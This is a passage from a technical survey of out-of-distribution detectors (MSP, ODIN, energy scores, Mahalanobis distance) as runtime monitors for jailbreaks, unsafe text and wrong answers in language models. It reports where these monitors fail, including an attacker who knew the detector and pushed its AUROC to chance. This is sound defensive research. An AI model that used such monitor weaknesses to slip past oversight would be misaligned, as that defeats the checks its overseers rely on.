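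The last row is more relevant to unsafe text than the main result, the drop from 34.7% to 4.3%. When the new classes came from the same collection as the old ones, ODIN still missed four in five images from the new classes.

ODIN was also tuned on OOD data, which an operator may not have. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose T from ten values up to 1000 and ε from 21 values up to 0.004. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to make little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that tuning this way gives a different ε for every OOD dataset, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD data. In the later OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, however, ODIN beat MSP on only one of the four tests.

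### From pixels to tokens

Liang and colleagues left applying ODIN to language for future work. MSP and temperature scaling need only logits, so a developer can compute both at every step of a language model's output. ODIN's small changes to pixel values are harder to carry over to text, because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary and can't be changed slightly. Swapping in a different token may change the meaning of the sentence.

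A developer could instead change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent tokens. Gradients can be calculated for embeddings, but a changed embedding generally doesn't correspond to any token, and the image experiments give no reason to expect larger gradients for familiar text. Each token in a response also has its own top probability and needs its own gradient, so scoring a response of 500 tokens would take 500 gradient calculations.

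As with the wedding toast, low confidence in text may also mean only that several wordings are good. The following probabilities are invented.

| Request | Likely first tokens | MSP | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | "Paris" 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Suggest a name for a kitten | "Luna" 0.12, "Milo" 0.11, "Poppy" 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Write a letter that tricks a bank's customers | "Dear" 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

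A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the response that names a kitten and passes the fraudulent letter. Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the model has many acceptable names to choose from. The letter gets a low score because the model complies confidently and letters usually begin with "Dear". Instruction tuning can also shift these probabilities for reasons unrelated to safety.

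In generated text, MSP measures the probability of the most likely token, even if the system sampled a different one. Perplexity, its counterpart for whole sequences, uses the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text.

### First-token confidence as a jailbreak detector

Chen and colleagues made the closest adaptation of ODIN to language models and called it Free Jailbreak Detection. They had observed that Llama 2's confidence in the first token of its response was usually lower for jailbreak prompts than for ordinary requests. The method puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt. It then computes the logits for the first token of the response, divides them by a temperature and takes the highest softmax probability. If this probability is below a threshold, the method flags the prompt.

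The added instruction serves the same purpose as ODIN's change to the pixels, but it uses real tokens and needs no gradient. It is meant to raise confidence more on ordinary prompts than on jailbreaks. The model can continue its response to the user from the same first token, so detection adds almost no time. On a set of ordinary prompts, Llama 2 took 394 seconds without the detector and 396 seconds with it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, using the output probabilities of the first few tokens in a single forward pass.

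Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference in confidence. A jailbreak may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input. Safety training may keep refusal words probable even when the model is about to comply, so that they compete with compliance words. Jailbreak prompts may also be OOD. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the score measures the competition between refusal and compliance, and it should fail whenever the model complies and refusal words are improbable.

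The team tested six models from 2023 on prompts built from a list of harmful requests and on an equal number of ordinary prompts. The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of jailbreak, AutoDAN (generated automatically) and Cipher (requests in code). An AUROC below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident on the jailbreaks.

| Model | AutoDAN, without instruction | AutoDAN, full method | Cipher, without instruction | Cipher, full method |
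|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.863 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.472 | 0.822 |

On Vicuna 13B, first-token confidence without the instruction had an AUROC of 0.047 against AutoDAN, compared with 0.937 for the full method. The model was almost always more confident on a jailbreak than on an ordinary prompt. The 0.047 score already includes a temperature of 1.99 chosen on training data, so it differs from the full method only in lacking the instruction.

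An operator who knew about this reversal could flag high confidence instead and get an AUROC of 0.953, slightly better than the full method. The same rule on Llama 2 13B would give 0.11. Without labelled jailbreaks for the model, an operator can't tell whether to flag high or low confidence. This is a serious problem for the first premise, which requires the score to point in the same direction everywhere.

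Most of the improvement comes from the instruction. On Vicuna 7B, raw confidence had an AUROC of 0.162 against AutoDAN. Temperature scaling alone raised it to 0.171, the instruction alone to 0.786, and the two together to 0.796. Chen and colleagues' explanation for the temperature's effect is also incomplete. They argue that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence more on jailbreaks because their remaining logits are more even, but the best temperatures for the full method were below 1 on Vicuna 13B (0.35) and Guanaco 13B (0.79), which makes the probabilities less even.

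Raising the temperature also reversed the order of two real prompts on Llama 2 7B, as in the three-logit example, but the differences were very small. At a temperature of 1, the top probability was 0.9999777 for the ordinary prompt and 0.9999807 for the jailbreak, which are identical when rounded to four decimal places. At 1.25, it was 0.9998197 for the ordinary prompt and 0.9998046 for the jailbreak.

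A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Against AutoDAN on Vicuna 13B, the full method caught 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were jailbreaks, it would catch about 95 of them and raise about 1,190 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Chen and colleagues also trained the instruction itself, replacing its words with embeddings fitted on ordinary prompts and two kinds of jailbreak, one of them AutoDAN. On Vicuna 7B, this raised AUROC from 0.796 to 0.997 against AutoDAN. AUROC rose less against jailbreaks that were not in the training set, from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher and from 0.799 to 0.858 for hand-written ones. Lee and Kang found a similar gap when they tested fitted image detectors on new datasets. Training on labelled jailbreaks also makes the detector more like a guard model than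 an OOD detector.

An attacker who knew both the model and the detector reduced the original method's AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.476, which is no better than guessing. Prompts prepared on a different model were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.90.

All these figures are for prompts. The method computes its score before the model writes a response, and the labels record whether the prompt was a jailbreak, so the test doesn't cover ordinary questions that receive dangerous advice. Averaging confidence over up to ten tokens of the response helped in some cases but made detection of AutoDAN considerably worse, which suggests the score may not work well on full responses.

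The team used jailbreaks prepared on other models to test Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT-3.5, the newest models it tried. The full method had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama 3 and 0.94 to 0.96 on ChatGPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues warn that the method won't work equally well on all models and versions, because they differ in their sensitivity to prompts. The reversal on Vicuna is a good reason to test each new model separately.

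### Gradients and entropy inside the model

Some detectors use a language model's gradients without changing its input. GradSafe, which Chen and colleagues included in their comparison, pairs a prompt with a reply that agrees to the request and analyses the resulting gradients. It needs an extra forward and backward pass, and it can't run on models like ChatGPT whose gradients are not available. Across the six models and four groups of jailbreaks in the main tests, GradSafe's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The full first-token method ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, and first-token confidence without the instruction ranged from 0.05 to 0.98. GradSafe's highest AUROC was slightly below the full method's, but it never fell below 0.5, which would mean its ranking was reversed.

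Other detectors look at uncertainty in the middle of the network. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen3 8B, a model from 2025. They took the features from an intermediate layer and passed them directly through the model's output layer, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. They then computed the entropy,

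H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Unlike MSP, entropy takes every token's probability into account.

The average entropy of a prompt was an unreliable signal. On one pair of harmful and harmless datasets, its AUROC was 0.67 on Llama, 0.89 on Qwen and 0.62 on Gemma. The team got better results by measuring how often entropy moved in a chosen direction from one token to the next, at a layer about 69% of the way through the network. Over six pairs of datasets, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 on Gemma. However, entropy tended to fall on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma, so a developer needs labelled examples to know which direction to use, as with first-token confidence.

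The result also depended heavily on the harmless prompts. When the team used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the mean AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, all below 0.5, which means the harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues call this a diagnostic result rather than a failure, since most requests to an assistant are routine. It is still a failure for a deployed monitor, because legitimate requests, such as a novelist's question about drugs, can resemble harmful ones. The score may reflect the style or length of the prompts. The team leaves comparisons with detectors based on length, topic and wording to future work, along with tests on aligned models and on models that reason before answering. Like Chen and colleagues, they scored prompts, and they did not check whether the models produced anything harmful.

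A developer can also prompt a model for a safety judgement and compute it from the logits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 9. They argue that much of the vocabulary is irrelevant to whether a request is safe, so they use only the logits of the ten digits. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities, and the malicious score is the average grade weighted by those probabilities. A second prompt asks how benign the request is and produces a benign score in the same way. The method subtracts the benign score from 9 and averages the result with the malicious score. For example, a malicious score of 7 and a benign score of 1 give (7 + (9 − 1))/2 = 7.5.

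SelfGrader's calculation resembles MSP, but its score measures danger instead of confidence. If the model is certain that a request deserves a 9, the request gets a high danger score. Under MSP, the same certainty would count as evidence that the request is in-distribution. SelfGrader's standard of harm comes from the grading instructions and from worked examples that cover the developer's policy. A developer with a stricter policy can rewrite these, which isn't possible with MSP because it has no setting that refers to harm.

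## Energy scores

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on how high the logits are overall, which often makes it a better detector for images. This is a weakness with language models, because ordinary next-token training doesn't determine how high the logits should be.

### From logits to energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the score as a replacement for MSP on any trained classifier. For logits f_k(x) and a temperature T,

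E(x) = −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

At T = 1, the energy is minus the log of the sum in the softmax denominator. The detector flags inputs with high energy.

In the earlier example, the cat, with logits of (4, 1), and the airplane, with logits of (1, −2), had the same MSP. Their energies are −4.05 and −1.05, so a detector that flags energies above −2 flags the airplane and passes the cat.

The two scores are related by

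log MSP(x) = f_max(x) + E(x)

where f_max is the top logit. A familiar image tends to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, and adding the two cancels much of the difference. For the cat the sum is 4 − 4.05, for the airplane 1 − 1.05, and both equal −0.05. Liu and colleagues give a real case in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

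"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" keeps the temperature T at 1 because raising it made the energy score worse in the paper's tests, although it helps ODIN. At very high temperatures, the energy score ranks images by their average logit, so the largest logit counts no more than the others.

### The link to input density

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the score. Any energy function can define a probability density over inputs,

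p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / C

where C is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Taking logs gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log C. Nobody can compute C for images, but it is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy is the same as ranking them by this density. They conclude that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs and MSP is not.

The algebra is correct, but p(x) is only the density that the logits define. It matches the density of the training data only if training makes it match, and an ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, not the probability of the image. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) had earlier interpreted a classifier's logits this way, and it added a separate training objective for log p(x), which requires generating sample images from the model during training.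 *AutoCLIP* (2023) also notes that the density interpretation works best for classifiers trained with an energy-based loss.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee better detection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the density from Grathwohl and colleagues' specially trained network had AUROCs of 0.67 on house numbers, 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.75 on photographs of faces, compared with 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78 for Liu and colleagues' energy score on an ordinary network. The networks differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that density is not the main reason the score works. Glow, a generative model that estimates density directly, had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers because it nearly always assigned them a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images.

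*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. Training raises a class's logit on images that resemble that class's examples, so a trained image classifier tends to assign low logits to every class when an image resembles none of them. The formula does not guarantee this.

### Results on images and energy fine-tuning

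The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, miss rate | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, miss rate | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 0.911 | 74.6% | 0.774 |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 0.933 | 54.0% | 0.841 |
| Energy score after fine-tuning | 3.3% | 0.989 | 47.6% | 0.885 |

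On CIFAR-10, the energy score cut MSP's miss rate by 18 percentage points but raised AUROC by only 0.01. On textures and house numbers, it lowered the miss rate but also slightly lowered AUROC, so its advantage depends on where the operator sets the threshold. In the later OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, the energy score beat MSP on only one of the four tests.

The last row of the table comes from an optional step that trains the energy directly. Liu and colleagues continued training the classifier on its usual images together with a large auxiliary collection of web images that served as OOD examples. To the usual classification loss they added two penalties with a weight of 0.1:

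- for an ID image, max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
- for an OOD image, max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The margins m_in and m_out set how low ID energies and how high OOD energies should be. With hypothetical margins of −7 and −3, an ID image with an energy of −5 has a penalty of 4, and an OOD image with an energy of −4 has a penalty of 1. ID images with energies below m_in and OOD images with energies above m_out have no penalty. Classification error hardly changed, going from 5.2% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

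The test datasets differed from the auxiliary collection, so the gain is not simply the artefact that Lee and Kang found in fitted detectors. However, the auxiliary images came from a source of 80 million varied pictures, which probably includes images similar to those in most test sets. A language model developer would need a similarly broad collection of unfamiliar text. Using unsafe text instead would produce something closer to a guard model.

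### The constant that softmax ignores

Suppose an input produces logits of 10, 9 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0001. A second input whose logits are each 5 higher has the same probabilities, but its energy is −15.31 instead of −10.31. The second input therefore looks much more familiar by the energy score, although the network makes the same prediction with the same confidence.

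The constant can also differ from one input to the next. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding any function c(x) to all the logits for an input x leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The energy becomes E(x) − c(x), so a suitable c can produce any ranking of inputs.

The next-token training loss doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. The loss is minus the log-probability of the correct token, which depends only on the softmax probabilities. Its gradient with respect to each logit is that token's probability, with 1 subtracted if it is the correct token. These gradients sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together.

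*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) presents a training method that changes a model's energies without changing its probabilities, loss or gradients. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final features and a list of numbers for that token, called an output embedding. After every training step, the method subtracts the average output embedding from each token's embedding, which keeps the average logit at zero. Suppose two texts have energies of −12 and −10 and average logits of 3 and −1. Centring changes the energies to −9 and −11, so the second text now has the lower energy, although the model would continue both texts exactly as before.

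When the logits are centred, the energy equals the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary, so it can be computed from the probabilities and gives no further information about the input.

In practice, the level of the logits isn't arbitrary, because the same weights produce the logits for every text, and the starting weights and regularisation limit how far they move. The energy score may therefore work on a particular language model, but this has to be tested on that model, because a good result on image classifiers or another language model is only weak evidence that it will.

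### Z-loss

Some developers do train the level of the logits, for a different reason. Very large logits cause rounding errors that can make training unstable. To prevent this, developers can add a penalty called z-loss,

λ · (log Z)², with Z = Σ_k exp(f_k)

where λ is usually 0.0001. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an open language model trained with this penalty, and *PLaMo-100B* (2024) describes a Japanese model trained with a version of it. It was still a standard baseline in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026).

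At a temperature of 1, log Z is minus the energy, so z-loss is λ times the squared energy. It adds about 0.011 to the loss for the logits 10, 9 and 1, and about 0.023 for 15, 14 and 6. Lowering the first three logits by 10.31, to −0.31, −1.31 and −9.31, removes the penalty without changing the network's predictions. Their energy is then 0, and each logit equals the log of its token's probability.

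If z-loss works as intended, it should make the energy score less useful. Energies on training text should gather around zero, whether the text is common or rare. The penalty sets no target for text unlike the training data, so its energy could be above or below zero. A detector that flags only high energy would miss text with energy below zero. An operator could flag large deviations in both directions, but the penalty gives no reason to expect unfamiliar text to deviate much. Unlike Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning, which pushes ID and OOD energies apart, z-loss has the same target for all training text.

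This effect on detection is inferred from the formula rather than measured. Stollenwerk and colleagues studied stability in small models, with up to 221 million parameters, and did not test energy as a detector. They found that the average logit diverged at high learning rates without regularisation, while z-loss held it at a negative value, as the theory predicts. The z-loss weight of 0.0001 is small, so useful differences in energy may survive. The PLaMo developers found that z-loss often changed more than other measures when a bug disrupted training. This shows that log Z can reveal a faulty model, but detecting unfamiliar text is a different task.

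Other methods for controlling the logits also affect the score. According to Stollenwerk and colleagues, Gemma 2 replaces each logit f with 30 · tanh(f/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 30 and 45 become about 22.8 and 27.2, so a gap of 15 shrinks to about 4.3. To compare energies across models, an operator would need to know which of these methods each developer used.

### Energy for reward models

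LeVine and colleagues applied the energy score to a reward model in 2023. Such a model gives a response r to a prompt p a single logit L(p, r), the reward. They treated two responses to the same prompt as the two classes:

S = −log(exp(L(p, r₀)) + exp(L(p, r₁)))

For rewards of 2 and 1 the score is −2.31, and for −2 and −3 it is 1.69.

The test used a reward model for summaries. The ID data were English prompts and summaries, and the OOD data were translations into French, Spanish and German. AUROC was 0.73 when only the summaries were translated, 0.63 when only the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. In a second test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced random words, and detection improved as they changed more words. The score detected foreign languages and scrambled text, neither of which is harmful in itself. Translation did reduce the reward model's accuracy in picking the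 preferred summary, from 72% to 66% when only the summaries were translated and to 64% when the prompts were translated too.

The score also mixes unfamiliarity with quality. Two bad but ordinary summaries would have low rewards and therefore high energy. When there is only one response to judge, as in a runtime monitor, the formula reduces to −L(p, r), the negative of the reward. If people had preferred harmless responses in the training data, this score could well flag harmful ones, because the reward model would have learned from their judgements, as a guard model does.

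### Detecting errors in language model output

More recent work applies energy to language models to find wrong answers, often called hallucinations. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve on semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. If five sampled answers all mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero, but in some datasets nearly half of these unanimous answers are wrong.

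Ma and colleagues use the negative logit of each generated token as its energy and average this over each answer. They then add up the averages within a group of answers and divide by the total number of sampled answers. They tested this score on two sets of factual questions. Compared with semantic entropy, it raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.72 to 0.76 and from 0.70 to 0.75 with Qwen3 8B, and from 0.77 to 0.80 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a model from Baidu. When all the sampled answers agreed, semantic entropy is no better than chance, while the energy score had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67.

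They acknowledge that logits are not true energies, because the training loss doesn't fix their values. This affects their formula, in which a lower score is meant to indicate a more reliable answer. If every answer has an average logit of 20, a group of three matching answers out of five scores −12 and a group of five scores −20, so agreement counts in an answer's favor. If z-loss has lowered that average to −0.5, the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, and agreement counts against the answer.

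In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) tested the energy score itself, which they call marginal energy, on nine benchmarks. At each step, this score depends on the text so far but not on which token the model generates next. They scored only the tokens containing the answer, such as "Rome", and took either the highest or the lowest value among them. The table shows how well the highest value detects wrong answers, measured by AUROC. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in IMDB, it judges whether a film review is positive.

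| Model | MNLI | Maths problems | IMDB | Trivia | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

On MNLI, instruction tuning reversed the ranking in both families, but in opposite directions. Using the lowest value instead gave 0.71 on maths problems for Llama 3 Instruct but only 0.14 on IMDB. An operator would need labelled errors to choose the right version for each task, but that version might not work for the next model.

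Their main proposal, spilled energy, compares numbers from two consecutive steps. The first is the logit the model gives "Rome" after "The capital of Italy is". The second comes from the next step, once "Rome" is part of the text, and is the log-sum-exp of that step's logits, meaning the log of their summed exponentials. If the logits were true energies, both numbers would measure the energy of "The capital of Italy is Rome", so Minut and colleagues treat a difference between them as a sign of error. But a language model with perfect probabilities could still have a large difference, since adding a constant to all of the next step's logits changes the second number without changing the first or any probabilities. If z-loss had brought every energy to zero, the difference would be the log-probability of "Rome".

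Spilled energy still did better than the plain energy score on average, with AUROCs of 0.73 on Llama 3 Instruct and 0.77 on Mistral Instruct. Classifiers trained on the models' internal features averaged 0.64 and 0.66 across the benchmarks, mostly because they did poorly on tasks they hadn't been trained on. The comparison with these classifiers is evidence for scores that need no training.

However, the method depends on finding the answer tokens, and a fraudulent letter has no single answer token to examine. Finding these tokens improved average AUROC by about 24% for spilled energy. Without this step, the score often flagged punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible.

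Two related papers also aim to detect errors. *HalluField* (2025) found larger changes in energy and entropy for hallucinated answers on three small models, though how well these changes distinguished right from wrong answers depended on the sampling temperature. *HalluSAE* (2026) uses the word "energy" for a quantity computed from a model's internal features, so its results are only weak evidence about the logit-based score.

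None of these four papers tests whether energy detects harmful text. Minut and colleagues come closest by using WinoBias, a benchmark that tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. Across six models, AUROCs on WinoBias were 0.50 to 0.61 for spilled energy and 0.47 to 0.58 for the plain energy score.

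## Feature-density detectors

MSP, ODIN and the energy score are all computed from the logits. A feature-density detector instead uses the features that produce the logits, and compares them with the features of a reference set. An input far from every example in the reference set gets a high score even if the network is confident about its answer. Of the main image detectors, feature-density detectors test unfamiliarity most directly. In a language model, however, the features reflect a text's topic, language and style as well as any harm in it, so a text can be far from the reference set for reasons unrelated to harm.

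### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the standard version for image classifiers. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the features z of each one, just before the final layer. Averaging the features within each class gives a class mean μ_c. The developer then computes a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how images vary around their own class mean in every direction. The means and the matrix define one Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution per class, all with the same shape. For a new image, the detector computes the distance to each class,

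d_c(z) = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

and uses the smallest one as the OOD score. Lee and colleagues leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts each difference for how much familiar images vary in that direction. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 away from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2/2 = 1 and 2/0.5 = 4. The second point is more unusual because members of the class vary less in that direction. If a second class has its mean at (0, 3), the point (0, 2) is only 1/0.5 = 2 from that class, so its score falls from 4 to 2.

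Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians with the known result that if each class's features follow a Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian. As a check, they labelled test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets. This is good evidence that the means and covariance capture what separates the classes, but it provides little evidence about the regions far from every class, where OOD images should be.

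The detector also has two refinements. It changes each pixel slightly, as ODIN does, but to reduce the distance to the nearest class. It also takes a weighted sum of distances computed at several layers. The table shows the effect for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers.

| Detector | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.5% | 0.939 |
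| Mahalanobis with pixel change | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The plain distance did better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN, so much of the method's early reputation came from the refinements. The pixel change is as hard to adapt to tokens as ODIN's. Combining layers is easy in a language model, but it requires choosing weights for them. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on validation samples and report that tuning on training data alone worked about as well.

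### Relative and nearest-neighbour distances

The plain distance is weakest on near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, blame irrelevant feature directions, the problem that Li and colleagues also found. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term,

r(z) = min_c d_c(z)² − d₀(z)²

where d₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data, ignoring the classes. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about the same to both terms and cancel out.

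Suppose two equally common classes have means at (0, 0) and (8, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25 as before. The background Gaussian has its mean at (4, 0) and variances of 20 and 0.25.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

The point (0, 1) belongs to the first class apart from an odd value in the second feature, while (4, 0) lies halfway between the classes. The Mahalanobis distance ranks them equally, and the relative distance correctly ranks (4, 0) as less familiar. But the relative distance also gives (0, 2) the same low score as (0, 1), although (0, 2) is four standard deviations from anything in the reference data. If harmful text differs from ordinary text mainly in a direction that doesn't separate the reference classes, the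 relative distance won't reflect that difference.

Ren and colleagues included one test on text, in which they used BERT, an early language model, to detect requests outside the known categories of a task assistant. The relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After they trained BERT to classify the known categories, both distances reached 0.98. They suggest that this training removes most of the irrelevant features. A general-purpose assistant isn't trained to classify requests this way, so its features are probably more like those of the original BERT.

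A nearest-neighbour detector stores the features of the reference examples, usually scaled to length 1, and scores a new example by its distance to its k-th closest neighbour among them, for some chosen k. It doesn't assume that the reference features form any particular shape, and several separate clusters are no problem because only the closest examples affect the score. In the OpenOOD v1.5 comparison, this detector beat the Mahalanobis distance on all four tests.

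Müller and Hein (2025) found that the Mahalanobis distance failed on many networks because the lengths of their feature vectors varied far more than a Gaussian allows. In these networks, an image with a short feature vector got a low score whether or not it was familiar, and even plain black images could pass as ID. Their method, *Mahalanobis++*, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Over 44 ImageNet classifiers, this cut the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 53.0% for the energy score. It helped little or not at all on the few networks whose feature lengths did not vary this much.

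Müller and Hein tested their method only on images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead and also reports its gains on image benchmarks, where average near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Scaling a language model's features to length 1 would be easy to try, but these results don't show whether it would help detect unsafe text.

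### What changes in a language model

A language model has no natural classes for the Gaussians. If each token in the vocabulary were a class, the class for "the" would contain every passage that continues with "the", whatever its topic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) therefore fits one Gaussian to all the training texts. With only one class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so the original relative distance is always zero and the developer has to find a different background.

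A single Gaussian also has to cover many topics and languages. Suppose half of an assistant's reference texts are about cooking and half are about law. Along one feature direction, the two topics cluster around −5 and 5, each with a variance of 1. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1 + 25 = 26, so a typical recipe gets a distance of 5/√26, or about 0.98. A text at 0 resembles neither cluster but gets a distance of 0, so the detector treats it as more familiar than a typical recipe. A nearest-neighbour detector would correctly treat the recipe as more familiar.

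The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 features per token at each layer, so the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer than 4,097 reference texts has no inverse. To handle this, detectors ignore the correlations between features, reduce the number of features, or pull the estimate toward a simpler matrix. Accounting for covariance still seems worthwhile, as *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports that doing so separates safe from toxic text much better.

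The developer must then choose which features to use. Llama 3 8B produces a feature vector for each token at each of its 32 layers, so a 500-token response produces 16,000 vectors. The 2022 paper on conditional language models averages the final encoder layer over the input tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds a Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, which already has two classes, and averages the second-to-last layer. Others use only the last token of the prompt. The choice affects what the score is sensitive to. For example, averaging over a 500-token response gives ten dangerous tokens only 2% of the weight.

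None of these choices isolates harm, because the features also encode topic, language, tone and position in the text, which the model needs to predict the next token. A change in any of these can move the features farther than a harmful request does.

### Several clusters in text features

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, reduced the encoder features of translation models to two dimensions and plotted them. The points formed several clusters, which contradicts the single-Gaussian assumption. A few plots of translation models are limited evidence about assistants, but an assistant's traffic is probably more varied, so its features would likely form more clusters.

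Their alternative uses the model's output probabilities and needs no access to its features. The version with a reference set averages the next-token probabilities over all steps of a generated text, which gives one distribution over the vocabulary, and does the same for each reference text. The score is the smallest divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) between the generated text's average and any reference average. This is a nearest-neighbour search among probability distributions, so it works with any number of clusters.

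A second version needs no reference texts. It measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform at each step, then averages the results. The rule as written in the paper flags texts with unusually concentrated probabilities, which is the opposite of what MSP does.

Darrin and colleagues tested translation models on closely related languages (such as Catalan for a model trained on Spanish) and on unfamiliar subjects such as medicine. They tested a dialogue model on other kinds of conversation. They also asked BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned model, to translate several languages. The OOD language was German, which BLOOMZ's developers had not specifically trained it on. The table gives AUROCs, with MSP and energy averaged over tokens.

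| Detector | New language | New subject | New dialogue | German on BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Energy score | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Rainproof, no reference set | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Rainproof, with reference set | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The Mahalanobis distance did fairly well despite the clusters, and clearly better than MSP and energy on dialogue, so the detector can still be useful when its assumption about shape is wrong. The last column, which covers the only general-purpose model, is more relevant to assistants. Every detector did worse on that model, and the best reached only 0.71 at recognising an entire language.

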